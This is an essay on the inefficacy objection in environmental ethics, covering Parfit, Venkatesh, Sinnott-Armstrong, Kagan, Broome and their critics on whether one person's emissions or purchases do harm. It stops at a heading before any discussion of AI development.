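# Individual Responsibility for Collective Harms: The Debate in Environmental Ethics and Its Bearing on AI Development

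## What the question is, and why one person's act may seem to change nothing

A collective harm is one that many people's acts produce together, though no single act seems to make a difference. Climate change is the usual example. Billions of journeys, meals and purchases warm the planet, but it would probably be no cooler if one of those journeys had not taken place. Environmental ethicists have long debated whether one person's restraint achieves anything and, if it does not, whether people still have a duty to restrain themselves. The same questions come up about voting, eating meat and buying cheap clothes, and in 2022 Erik Persson and Maria Hedlund asked a version of them about the development of artificial intelligence.

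Much of the argument centres on an imaginary case called Drops of Water, which Derek Parfit (1984) adapted in *Reasons and Persons* from an earlier case by Jonathan Glover. Parfit's version has a thousand thirsty men. Julia Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses ten thousand, which makes the point clearer. The men are in a desert, in intense pain from thirst. Ten thousand other people near the desert each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will be taken to the men and shared equally among them. If everyone pours, each man drinks a pint and his pain goes away. If one woman keeps her pint, each man gets about a twentieth of a millilitre less, a single drop, which is too little for him to notice. She reasons that the men will suffer just as much whether or not she pours, so she may as well keep her water. But the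 other 9,999 people can reason the same way, and if they all do, the men get no water.

Her reasoning is an example of the inefficacy objection, which holds that a person has no reason to perform an act, or to refrain from one, if doing so would not change the outcome. Even someone who cares a great deal about the thirsty men can raise it in good faith because, as Nefsky observes, a pint that does not change their pain looks superfluous to the goal of relieving it.

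The objection is most awkward for act-consequentialism, the theory that whether an act is right depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes. The theory ought to favor relieving ten thousand people of agony, yet it seems to give no one a reason to pour. The problem remains even if we reject the theory. Nikhil Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, points out that most people believe both that they ought to join in collective efforts to make things better and that whether they ought to do an act depends a lot on the difference it would make. These beliefs conflict here, and he thinks the conflict explains part of the paralysis of individuals and whole societies over problems like climate change.

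### Bad arithmetic

Venkatesh describes several simple mistakes in reasoning that account for some of the apparent futility. One is to conclude that acting is pointless because the problem will still exist whatever one person does. Climate change will still exist, but it comes in degrees, and a person's actions could affect how far it goes and how much harm follows. Similarly, a doctor can have good reason to treat a patient whose disease will still exist tomorrow. Another mistake is to dismiss one person's effect because the problem is huge. A small effect is still an effect, and it may be small only in comparison with the problem. Global poverty is vast, yet helping one poor child get an education could change much of that child's life.

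A subtler mistake is to infer "my doing it changes nothing" from "if very few people did this, nothing would change". A few votes cannot save a candidate who is far behind. But one vote decides the election if the other voters are evenly split, and a voter can rarely rule that out beforehand.

Drops of Water is a hard case because the woman with the pint doesn't have to make any of these mistakes. She can agree that thirst comes in degrees, that small effects count and that most of the others will pour theirs. She claims only that one drop is too little for a thirsty man to feel.

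It would be the opposite mistake to dismiss the puzzle by reasoning that, since ten thousand pints relieve ten thousand men, each pint relieves one man. Parfit replies that the cart shares the water equally, so no man goes from nothing to a full pint because of her. Nor can she claim credit for a one-man share of the total relief, since counting shares gives bad advice in other cases. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, who can be brought up by a lift that runs on the weight of four people standing on a platform. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other lives single-handed. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners would have come up anyway, and ten people die who could have been saved. The fifth person should instead compare what happens if she joins with what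 happens if she does not, and the same comparison makes the pint look useless.

Parfit nevertheless doubted that the pint is useless. In his version with a thousand men and a thousand pints, suppose the cart already holds a hundred pints. Assume that a man's pain cannot ease by an amount too small for him to notice. Then the hundred-and-first pint leaves each man's pain at least as bad as before, and so does each later pint. Assume also that "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step, as "at least as tall as" does. It follows that a man who drinks a whole pint is in at least as much pain as a man who drinks a tenth of one. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first. He thinks that pain can ease by less than the sufferer can detect, so each pint does a little good to each of a thousand people. Someone who rejects the second assumption instead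 must accept that a series of pints can relieve pain even though no pint in the series does.

The argument is a version of an old paradox, known as the sorites or the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. This is a reason to be cautious about what the argument proves. Those who think a single pint matters take the absurd conclusion as proof that some drop must make a difference. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky replies that nobody has solved the sorites, and that an unsolved paradox is weak grounds for rejecting an opponent's view.

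### Too small to matter, or done by someone else anyway

The problem so far has been that one person's act is so small. Venkatesh's main contribution is to distinguish this problem from a quite different way in which an act can change nothing.

In a tiny-contribution case, one act seems to change nothing because its effect is so small. Drops of Water is one example, and a Sunday drive for fun, which emits a few kilograms of carbon dioxide, looks like another. In a replacement case, which philosophers also call pre-emption, one act changes nothing because someone else would do the same in its place, even if the act itself does enormous harm. Venkatesh takes his illustration from Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described a chemist named George. George is offered a job in chemical weapons research. He believes, let us suppose correctly, that nobody should develop such weapons, but he also knows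 that if he turns the job down, another chemist will take it and do equivalent work. George's research could help to kill thousands of people, but his refusal would save none of them.

The difference matters because the most popular answer to tiny-contribution cases does not reach replacement cases. That answer appeals to thresholds, points at which one more contribution sets off a change in the outcome. A person rarely knows where the thresholds lie, so each contribution has some chance of being the one that crosses a threshold and does serious damage. Its expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, and the results added up) is then above zero. For a single possible harm, the difference that an act makes can be written as

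expected difference = size of the harm × (probability of the harm if the person acts − probability of the harm if the person refrains).

When someone's small contribution might cross a threshold, the two probabilities differ slightly, and a large enough harm can make up for the small difference. George would certainly cross a threshold by taking the job, but the next chemist would certainly cross it if George refused, so in his case both probabilities are 1. Their difference is zero, and so is the product, however large the harm.

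Real replacements are seldom so certain. If there were one chance in ten that the post would stay empty, George's refusal would cut the expected harm by a tenth. Venkatesh notes that other uncertainties could have the opposite effect, for instance that the rival might pursue more dangerous research than George would. Refusing could therefore raise the expected harm, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on facts about the rival and the labour market that are unrelated to the size of George's contribution.

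Climate change may involve both problems, because a household's emissions are tiny and other people's emissions may partly replace them. Venkatesh describes two ways this could happen. First, the supply of fossil fuel is finite, so if people are going to burn all of it anyway, someone else will burn whatever one person leaves unused. Second, under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits total emissions and firms buy permits to emit. When a household stops buying carbon-heavy goods, the firms that made them need fewer permits, and other firms buy those permits and emit in their place. Venkatesh does not think either mechanism fully offsets a person's cut, since many emissions need no permit, some fuel may stay in the ground, and burning it more slowly may itself reduce the harm. He concludes only that cutting a tonne of one's own emissions probably cuts the world's total by less than a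 tonne.

Competition also produces replacement. Venkatesh borrows an example from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who studied the global clothing industry. A factory owner who pays more and shortens the working day loses orders to a rival who does neither, and the multinational at the top of the supply chain can say much the same about its own competitors. Workers feel the harsh conditions at each firm, but if the pressure is as strong as the firms believe, no firm can end those conditions by acting alone.

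Philosophers disagree about whether tiny contributions and replaceable ones pose one problem or two. Venkatesh thinks they raise the same difficulty for a consequentialist, who wants to condemn an act but can find no difference that it makes. Nefsky thinks the problems are separate. She contrasts Drops of Water with a variant in which a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart once everyone has had the chance to pour. She thinks there must be more reason to pour in the original, where the men's relief still depends on what people do, than in the variant, where it is already settled. George's case, on her view, belongs with the settled ones and raises the question of why anyone should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen anyway, which may need a separate answer.

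Nefsky seems right that the questions differ, but George fits her second group imperfectly. Her machine fills the cart even if no one does anything. The weapons research will go ahead whatever George does, but only because some other chemist is willing to do it. If every chemist refused, it would stop. Young's clothing firms are in the same position.

The inefficacy objection can still succeed. Parfit adds to his story a late arrival who brings another pint when the cart is already full. Pouring it in would only waste it, so this person has no reason to pour, and a theory that implied otherwise would be wrong.

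### Two meanings of "effective"

People who ask whether individual responsibility for climate change is effective may be asking whether one person's act changes the outcome, or whether a society gets better outcomes by holding individuals responsible. The answers can differ, as another of Parfit's cases shows.

Many fishermen live off a large lake. Each one who does not limit his catch brings home more fish for the next few seasons. He lowers the total catch by much more than he gains, but the loss is spread so widely that it is trivial for each of the others. Because the fishermen all believe that trivial effects do not count morally, none of them holds back, and within a few seasons they cannot feed their children. One man's restraint would not have prevented this, since the others would have kept fishing, but a shared conviction that overfishing is wrong would have. Parfit says that fishermen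 who knew the facts, cared enough about each other and took trivial effects seriously would escape the disaster.

Conversely, an act might do real damage even though blaming people for it does no good, perhaps because the blame makes them resentful or takes pressure off a government that could fix the problem faster. Whether a practice of holding people responsible works depends on psychology and politics, so we can't settle it by calculating the effect of one person's emissions.

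In *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists* (2007), Dale Jamieson builds on this gap. He argues that utilitarians, who judge everything by its contribution to overall well-being, will sometimes get the best results by weighing each act and sometimes by attending to character instead. He thinks global environmental change calls for attending to character, because he expects the best results when people generally uncouple their own behaviour from that of others. A person with settled green habits acts without asking whether enough other people will join in. If Jamieson is right, the woman with the pint does harm by making the calculation at all, at least when her whole community makes it too. But his argument depends on a prediction about how people with such habits behave and what results from it, and that prediction could be wrong.

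"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Olle Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, draws the usual distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and open to praise or blame, for what has already happened. On the common account that Torpman follows, it requires that a person contributed to the outcome, acted voluntarily, could foresee the connection and could have done otherwise. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens or does not happen, and it requires, among other things, the ability to do something about it. Suppose that the cart has gone out half empty and a stranger drives up with a tanker of water. The stranger may have a forward-looking responsibility to get water to the men without being to blame for their thirst.

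A person can also meet a forward-looking responsibility through others. Torpman cites Robert Goodin's view that seeing to something means making sure some process is under way to bring it about, and checking now and then that it still works. On this view, someone could meet a responsibility for the climate by helping to get a working climate policy in place. Whether they must also give up their car remains unsettled.

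Most philosophers who write about climate change think that individuals have some duties concerning it. According to *Climate Change and Individual Duties*, a review of the literature, the remaining disagreement is about the nature of those duties and, above all, how far they extend. The inefficacy objection combines a claim, that a single act makes no difference, with an inference, that there is therefore no reason to refrain. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* divides the objection in much the same way. Some philosophers accept both parts and conclude that no one has to refrain, because no single act does harm. Others deny the claim, arguing that every act carries some expected harm. A third group grants the claim but rejects the inference, arguing that taking part in what harms people counts against an act even if the harm would have been just as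 great without it. The remaining view is that a person's main duty is to try to get governments to act, whatever she does about her own emissions.

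## The view that no single act does harm, so no one is obliged to refrain

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave this view its best-known defence in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He accepts that people are warming the planet, mostly by burning fossil fuels. He asks whether it is wrong for him to drive a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a fine Sunday afternoon, just for pleasure. He chose the example so that nothing important depends on the drive. He isn't going to work or to the shops, he doesn't need the drive to cure a depression, and he could have taken a hybrid. If this drive breaks no moral obligation, few ordinary activities that cause emissions will.

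He admits that the drive feels wrong to him, but he thinks the feeling needs a moral principle behind it. He considers the principles that might support it and rejects them all. His argument could fail because he rejects a principle for a bad reason or overlooks a good principle.

In *It's Not My Fault* he denies only that the Sunday driver violates an obligation. He says that governments must deal with climate change, that the United States has a special obligation to do so, and that individuals must press their governments to act. He also allows that it may be morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who save fuel deserve praise. In his view, it may even be right to condemn wasteful driving in public and to bring up children to feel guilty about it.

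Ned Hettinger, in teaching notes on *It's Not My Fault*, asks how the driver can have broken no obligation and still be someone who ought to feel guilty. If he ought to feel guilty, he seems to have failed to do something he ought to have done. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that guilt is sometimes useful even when nobody has broken an obligation, because it changes how people behave. But he would then be conceding a good deal to those who want a social norm against wasteful driving.

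### Does the driver cause harm?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that a government's duty doesn't automatically pass to individuals when the government fails in it. If the government neglects an unsafe bridge, a passer-by doesn't acquire the duty to repair it. Nor must she fill in one crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone had filled in one. *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, a set of teaching notes by Chad Vance, gives a contrasting case in which a government closes its schools and parents plausibly have to teach their own children to read. Sinnott-Armstrong is right that some further principle has to show that the climate is more like the schools than the bridge. But the bridge example is less clear than he needs it to be. Hettinger imagines that the bridge will collapse and kill people, that filling in a crack is easy, and that the bridge would hold if most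 people did it. In that case, someone who walks past her crack seems to be shirking her share.

The most natural principle is what Sinnott-Armstrong calls the harm principle, that we are obliged not to perform acts that cause harm to others. An act clearly causes a harm if it is necessary for the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, or sufficient, meaning the act guarantees the harm by itself. The Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, since the planet will warm if he stays at home and would not warm if he were the only person driving. The drive would cause harm if his exhaust went straight into one person's lungs.

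Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins them makes no difference to the result, yet Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this person causes harm, because they intend the harm and the act is unusual. He compares this to how we say that a struck match, rather than the oxygen in the room, caused a fire, although the fire needed both. A Sunday drive is ordinary and the driver means no harm, so he sees no reason to pick it out from the other background conditions and call it a cause.

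This is the weakest step in the 2005 argument. Chad Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, changes the story so that the people at the cliff are pushing only for light exercise, foreseeing the death but not intending it. A jogger who sees that they will succeed anyway joins in for the same reason, and still seems to act wrongly. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don’t Join the Joyride*, make the opposite change. Their character Arthur hates humanity and wants to damage the environment, so he installs a large petrol engine in his back garden and runs it for an hour every Sunday. His act is intentional and unusual, but it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change while a driver who emits the same amount does not.

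Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that the drive would be harmless even if it raised the world's temperature by an infinitesimal amount, because people suffer from storms, floods, droughts and heat waves, and none of these can be traced to his drive. That's true, but we often can't trace effects that we have good reason to think exist. He also compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood. Vance makes the comparison more exact. He calculates that burning a gallon of fuel increases the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by the same proportion as a single drop increases a flood one metre deep and more than forty times the area of Vatican City. It's hard to believe that the drop hurts anyone, but the comparison shrinks the number of victims along with the amount of water. A flood of that size threatens one district, while climate change affects billions of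 people over centuries, so the same tiny fraction of the total harm is larger for the drive than for the drop.

### Groups, and "what if everyone did that?"

Even if the drive does no harm by itself, it might be wrong under the group principle, which forbids an act that makes a person a member of a group whose actions together cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that defenders of this principle assume what they need to prove, and he offers a counterexample. He imagines an airport where everyone is talking loudly and the noise makes some passengers miss their flights. He says, loudly but not too loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." He has joined a group that causes harm, but he doesn't seem to have done anything immoral, since the others were going to talk anyway.

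Whether chatting in the airport seems wrong depends on the details. In Vance's version, one of the passengers is carrying a kidney to someone who will die without it, and staff have handed out fliers warning that the noise may do harm. Skjerve and Lavik add signs asking people to keep their voices down or, in a separate version, paramedics trying to save injured people despite the noise. In these versions, it seems wrong to keep chatting even if everyone else does. Climate change is more like these versions than the original, because the harm is grave and people have heard plenty of warnings. The original case shows that joining a harmful group is sometimes innocent, which is enough to refute the principle as stated. But it does not refute Vance's narrower principle, which applies only when the group's harm is severe, the person intends or at least foresees it, and refraining requires little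 sacrifice. A later section discusses whether taking part can be wrong in itself.

Another familiar principle is that an act is wrong if it would be worse for everyone to do the same. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that it would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a particular person may decide not to have any. The principle also depends on how one describes the act. According to Vance's notes, a single Sunday drive by everyone on Earth would do little, since climate change comes from emissions all year round over decades. The driver also passes Immanuel Kant's stricter tests, according to *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, since everyone could drive such a vehicle without contradiction and the driver does not use anyone merely as a means.

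The example of having children refutes the simple principle, but it may not refute a better one. A person who stays childless can accept that everyone should have children only if they want them, because enough people do want them, but the driver can't so easily accept that everyone should burn as much fuel as they enjoy burning. Skjerve and Lavik also doubt that Sinnott-Armstrong has refuted universalising principles. They don't pursue the question because they think such principles miss the real reason for wanting people to pollute less, which is to reduce the harm from global warming.

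Sinnott-Armstrong argues more convincingly against the idea that we must already obey the laws a good government would pass. Even if the government should raise the tax on petrol, it doesn't follow that a driver must work out the extra tax and post a cheque.

Baylor Johnson had reached a similar conclusion in 2003 about the commons, a resource that many people can use freely, such as the lake on which Parfit's fishermen depend. He argued that the only point of restraining one's own use unilaterally is to avert the ruin of the commons. If the other users carry on as before, one person's restraint can't avert it, and so has no point. He thought users should work for a collective agreement instead.

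Johnson's argument is persuasive when ruin is all or nothing and nobody has a reason to hold back other than to prevent it. Neither condition clearly holds for the climate. Warming can be more or less severe, so restraint that can't prevent it might still reduce it, and a person may object to taking part in a harmful practice even if it will continue without her. Johnson's conclusion is therefore secure only if one person's restraint does no good at all, a claim that Sinnott-Armstrong later defended with a new argument.

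### Slimy oil and single molecules

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) argue in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gases solely for enjoyment. "Joyguzzling" is their word for the Sunday drive. They repeat the earlier concession that refraining may well be "optimal or virtuous", in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018).

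Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reply to critics who divide the total harm of climate change by total emissions and assign each driver a share. Like Parfit in his trapped miners example, they argue that what matters is the difference an additional act makes. Vance's notes illustrate the critics' mistake with a mental picture of an elephant. Many neurons together produce the picture, but it doesn't follow that each neuron produces a piece of it. Likewise, an act that contributes to a harm need not cause a particular part of it. Skjerve and Lavik accept this criticism but reject Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion.

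Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's new argument is that dangerous climate change is emergent. They call a property of a whole emergent if it arises from parts that lack it. Oil is slimy and yellowish, but no molecule of oil is either, and a single molecule does not cause a small part of the sliminess. They think that large groups of greenhouse gas molecules similarly increase the dangerous impacts of climate change, although single molecules do not. They also compare a drive to plucking one hair from someone's head, which makes no difference to whether he is bald.

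A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs and re-emits heat radiation whatever the other molecules are doing, so the claim has to be about the harm that warming does rather than warming itself. Richard Chappell argues in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) that it fails there too. He considers a quantity of gas large enough to cause some harm. If there is a smallest quantity that would have caused that harm, the molecule that brings the total up to it makes the difference. If there isn't, because more gas only makes the harm more likely, at least some of the additional molecules must raise the risk. A series of steps that each changed nothing, not even a probability, could not take us from no danger to great danger.

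Chappell also takes the comparison with oil to show that adding to a group can change an emergent property even though no member has that property. The question is what happens when someone adds a molecule to an atmosphere that already holds a great many, not whether a lone molecule in empty space damages the climate. He gives the example of ice. No single water molecule is ice, and it takes at least 275 of them to form its crystal structure, so going from 274 to 275 can determine whether there is ice.

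Chappell makes the same argument with one of Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's own examples. They find it implausible that one more molecule of oil could reduce an engine's chance of failing by some minute fraction. Chappell imagines a device that puts exactly *n* molecules of oil on the engine, with *n* gradually increasing. The engine fails with very little oil and runs with plenty, so there must be a smallest *n* at which it doesn't fail. If most molecules make less than an average difference, others must make more.

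The hair example suits Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong better, because baldness, like the heap, may have no exact boundary. Vance defends their view with a case of Parfit's that reverses Drops of Water. A thousand torturers each turn up a victim's electric current by too little for him to feel, and together they leave him in severe pain. Vance concludes that no torturer causes any harm, and that there is no fact about when the pain increased.

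The last section explained why this type of reasoning is disputed, but even if Vance is right about pain, much of the harm from climate change isn't vague in this way. A flood wall either holds or breaks, and a man caught behind it usually either drowns or survives. At most, the argument from vagueness could cover harms such as discomfort and hunger. The emergence argument does not establish that individual emissions never make a difference.

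Chappell also argues that, because we don't know how close we are to the thresholds, we should treat the expected harm of one more molecule as exactly one *n*th of the harm of *n* molecules. This requires a further assumption, such as that the molecule is equally likely to fall anywhere in the series. But we may know enough about the climate to think that today's emissions are more dangerous than average, or less. His basic reply doesn't need any such assumption.

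Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have another argument, which Chappell's reply does not refute. Even if the drive pushes the climate over a threshold, billions of other people are also emitting, so somebody else would have crossed it a fraction of a second later if the driver had stayed at home. Vance quotes Mark Budolfson making the same point. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about nine kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the world emits more than a thousand tonnes every second. At that rate, the drive would bring the threshold forward by less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

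This turns the tiny contribution into something like a replacement case. It is a serious argument about any threshold that the world will cross anyway, but it works less well for other thresholds. If people eventually stop adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, total emissions will stop rising at some level, possibly just below a threshold. Leaving one gallon permanently unburned could then prevent a harm altogether. How likely this is depends on how emissions end and how many thresholds there are. The philosopher John Broome thinks we have no reason to doubt that every bit of our emissions is harmful. The next section examines the case for counting at least the risk.

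### If the harm is very small, or nil

Skjerve and Lavik test the step from harmlessness to permission. They begin by separating three situations that they think the debate has run together.

In a so-called drop-in-the-ocean case, one act does a tiny but real amount of harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong say that if any harm at all were enough to create a moral requirement, we would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Vance's notes contain a similar objection: if emitting a little extra carbon dioxide were wrong, it would be wrong to go for a run, because runners breathe out more of it. (The runner is a bad example, because the carbon in his breath came from food crops that had recently taken it out of the air.) Skjerve and Lavik reply that a harm gives us a reason against an act, which we must weigh against the act's benefits. It is wrong to pinch someone's finger for no reason,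 even if the pain lasts only a second. A hot meal matters more than a joyride, which the driver could replace with a walk or a trip in an electric car.

That answers the objection about cooked food. But someone who pinches a finger for no reason gains nothing, while the Sunday driver gets an afternoon's pleasure. If the harm is small enough, the pleasure could outweigh it, even allowing for the electric car. Skjerve and Lavik say a little harm is enough if the act has no significant benefit, so their conclusion depends on how small the harm is and how we value the fun.

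In an overkill case, the harm will happen whatever the person does. For example, a man on a plane is having a severe allergic reaction to nuts, and another passenger keeps eating peanuts because the damage is already done. Most people would probably disapprove. Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether eating them violates an obligation, because they don't think emissions are like this. Climate change would be an overkill case only if we had already passed a decisive tipping point, or if it were politically impossible to avoid one. They don't think we know either.

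The remaining possibility is an emergence case, in which acts together cause harm that none of them causes alone. Sometimes this depends on how the acts combine, as when one person lights a stove in a tent and another seals the vents. With greenhouse gases only the total matters, so Skjerve and Lavik compare emissions to vaccination. One unvaccinated child usually endangers nobody else, but if too many parents refuse, the community loses herd immunity. The climate has many such thresholds. One rise in sea level could make certain Pacific islands uninhabitable, and another could flood Miami or Copenhagen.

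Skjerve and Lavik grant for the sake of argument that the joyride is a threshold case, and then look for a similar act that is plainly wrong. Two men come into a drugstore to buy all its packets of Sudafed. The pharmacist has good reason to think that they are going from shop to shop to collect ingredients for methamphetamine, and that if she refuses they will try the next one. Selling the medicine is legal and ordinary. She doesn't intend anyone to make drugs, and her refusal wouldn't prevent it. Skjerve and Lavik think she still has a duty to refuse.

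Skjerve and Lavik are probably right about the pharmacist, and her case is further evidence that an act can be wrong without being unusual, intended to harm or decisive. But it is a poor match for the Sunday drive, because it is a replacement case, closer to the chemist George and his weapons research than to a tiny contribution. She hands over a whole stock of an ingredient, and refusing would change nothing only because another shop would sell it. She also knowingly helps two particular people commit a crime, which is a recognised reason for blame independent of this debate. Skjerve and Lavik go on to claim that there are obligations in all cases like joyguzzling, because there are obligations in some and they know of no clear exception. A few examples don't support so strong a conclusion.

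Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the pharmacist, rests on a distinction between two kinds of moral obligation. A person has an autonomous obligation if she herself has sufficient moral reason to follow a norm. She has a heteronomous obligation if her community has sufficient moral reason to enforce the norm through praise, criticism and the guilt and pride people learn to feel. Whether one drive does harm bears on the driver's own reasons. But a community deciding whether to discourage joyguzzling has to consider all the drives together, and nobody in this debate denies that together they do harm.

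Skjerve and Lavik think that voting shows why we need the second idea. If a negligible effect removes any obligation not to drive, it seems to remove the obligation to vote as well, and Sinnott-Armstrong wants people to press their governments to act. Yet many of us accept a norm that citizens should vote. Corruption is another of their examples. A clerk may be right that refusing one bribe won't end corruption in the country, but laws against bribery are very hard to enforce where everybody reasons as he does.

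Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong limit their discussion to ordinary circumstances, in which no near-universal social norm forbids joyguzzling, and they allow that such a norm might create a moral requirement. Skjerve and Lavik answer that norms don't arise by themselves, and that whether to promote one is itself a moral question. This seems right, and Sinnott-Armstrong already goes some way towards accepting it in his remarks about praise and guilt. But it gives the driver's neighbours a reason to disapprove, provided that disapproval works, without giving the driver a reason of his own to stay at home. As evidence that disapproval works, Skjerve and Lavik rely mainly on how quickly the Me Too movement changed what people would tolerate in men's behaviour towards women. Sexual misconduct has identifiable victims who can speak for themselves, so it is uncertain how far the same kind of pressure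 would change people's driving.

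## The view that every act carries some expected harm

The most common answer to the inefficacy objection is that an act can be wrong because of what it might do, even if it will probably do nothing. Peter Singer (1980) and Alastair Norcross (2004) gave this answer when writing about meat. Shelly Kagan worked it out in the most detail in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011).

Kagan asks whether a shopper does any harm by buying a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. If the butcher ordered a replacement from the farm after every sale, a consequentialist could easily condemn the purchase. But real butchers don't order after every sale. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25, and the butcher orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then have no effect on the farm. But a shopper who doesn't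 know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. Her expected effect is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as he sold it.

The size of the crate makes no difference. If every *T*th purchase triggers an order for *T* chickens, and *h* is the harm of raising and killing one chicken, then

expected harm of one purchase = (1/*T*) × (*T* × *h*) = *h*.

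A bigger crate makes an effect less likely but proportionally larger, so the shopper doesn't need to know *T*. *T* doesn't have to be exact either. The butcher doesn't want to run out of birds or throw away more and more rotting ones, so over time his orders must roughly match his sales. Richard Chappell calls such effects "chunky impacts" in *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011).

Kagan points out that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total, including that purchase, is an exact multiple of 25, whatever the customer's place in line. Suppose 67 people buy chickens today. The butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed away. This is true even of the person who bought the fiftieth chicken, because the next customer would have bought the fiftieth instead. But if exactly 50 people buy chickens, he would have ordered only one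 crate had any of them stayed away, so all 50 make a difference. If *p* is the probability that the total is an exact multiple of *T*, the expected harm of a purchase is *p* × *T* × *h*, which equals *h* only if *p* is 1/*T*.

The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the buyer is equally likely to be at any point between two thresholds. This is reasonable if sales vary unpredictably by several crates from day to day, but it is false for a shopper with better information. Kagan imagines a caller proving to him that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. He then knows that his own purchase will harm no chicken. He accepts that, leaving aside any influence on other people, a consequentialist has no objection to the purchase.

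Mark Budolfson argues that real shoppers often know something similar, because suppliers have buffers that absorb small changes in demand. A later section examines the evidence. Norcross has defended the argument against critics who think the real causal mechanisms are too complicated for it. The estimate can also be far off without changing the verdict. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase is still wrong when it adds only about a hundredth of a chicken to expected production.

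Hedden also describes a case that this method can't handle. Infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone will spend eternity in hell if infinitely many of them flip their switches. Since one more flip cannot turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, the expected harm of each flip is zero. Hedden doesn't think this should trouble consequentialists much, because we have no settled opinion about whether flipping a switch in this case would be wrong.

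### Chaotic weather

In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Howard Nye sets out the argument for environmentally destructive acts in general. Its best-known defender on climate change is John Broome, who argues in *Against Denialism* (2019) that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Avram Hiller relied partly on the same reasoning in 2011, and Morgan-Knapp and Goodman defended it in 2015.

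Kabir Bakshi's *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (2023) sets out Broome's argument before attacking it. Broome thinks his opponents overlook that people cannot know the results of their acts, and so should judge an act by its expected effects. He thinks they also overlook that the atmosphere is chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed laws, but a tiny difference in its starting state can eventually lead to a completely different state.

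Broome infers that a single Sunday drive will make the weather entirely different a few decades from now. Typhoons will form at different times and places, and cholera will break out among different people, changing who lives and who dies. In his view, the drive is certain to do some harm, some good, or both. If Broome is right, Sinnott-Armstrong can still say that nobody could trace a particular flood to the drive, but he can't infer from this that the drive has no effect on floods.

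None of this shows that the drive is harmful on balance. Broome himself says it is about as likely to do good as harm. A walk in the park also disturbs the air and, by the same reasoning, will eventually alter who dies in typhoons. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman, whom Nefsky quotes in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* (2021), argue that a walker has no reason to expect the effects on the weather to be bad rather than good, whereas a car's exhaust also traps heat, which skews the possible effects slightly towards bad ones.

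The drive is like swapping one good card in a pack for a bad one and then reshuffling. The next hand will be quite different from the one the player would otherwise have had, and about as likely to be better as worse. But the average hand is now a little worse, so a player who wants to win should refuse the swap. Nevin Chellappah's *Collective Action & Climate Change* (2025) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a drive raises the chance of five droughts a year from 0.01 per cent to 0.010001 per cent. It adds that the possible effects form a symmetrical bell curve around a harmful average. The argument doesn't need the curve to have that shape, since expected harm depends only on the average.

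Nefsky doubts that the drive skews the odds toward harm. As the last section explained, other people's emissions will soon carry the atmosphere past almost any level that one driver helps it to reach, so the drive only makes it reach that level a tiny fraction of a second sooner. Nefsky accepts that, in a chaotic system, even this could move a storm or change its strength. But she sees no reason to expect the change to be for the worse, so the good and bad possibilities should cancel out. The one exception she allows is that global emissions might peak at exactly the point where they cross a threshold. She thinks this is highly unlikely but possible, so she grants that a drive has a tiny chance of doing harm.

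Nefsky is right that the reshuffling cancels out, but she seems to underestimate the effect of bringing warming forward by a fraction of a second. Suppose that warming increases the number of dangerous storms from ten a year to twelve. If a drive brings the whole increase forward by a moment, the world has one more moment at the rate of twelve and one fewer at the rate of ten. The expected number of storms rises slightly, even though chaos makes it impossible to predict which storms will occur. When people eventually stop adding greenhouse gas to the atmosphere, the drive will still have left more gas there than there would otherwise have been, since Broome says that part of the driver's contribution remains in effect forever. So if the risk rises with the amount of gas, the drive does some expected harm without any coincidence, though this reasoning doesn't show that the harm is large.

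### Broome's critics, and offsetting

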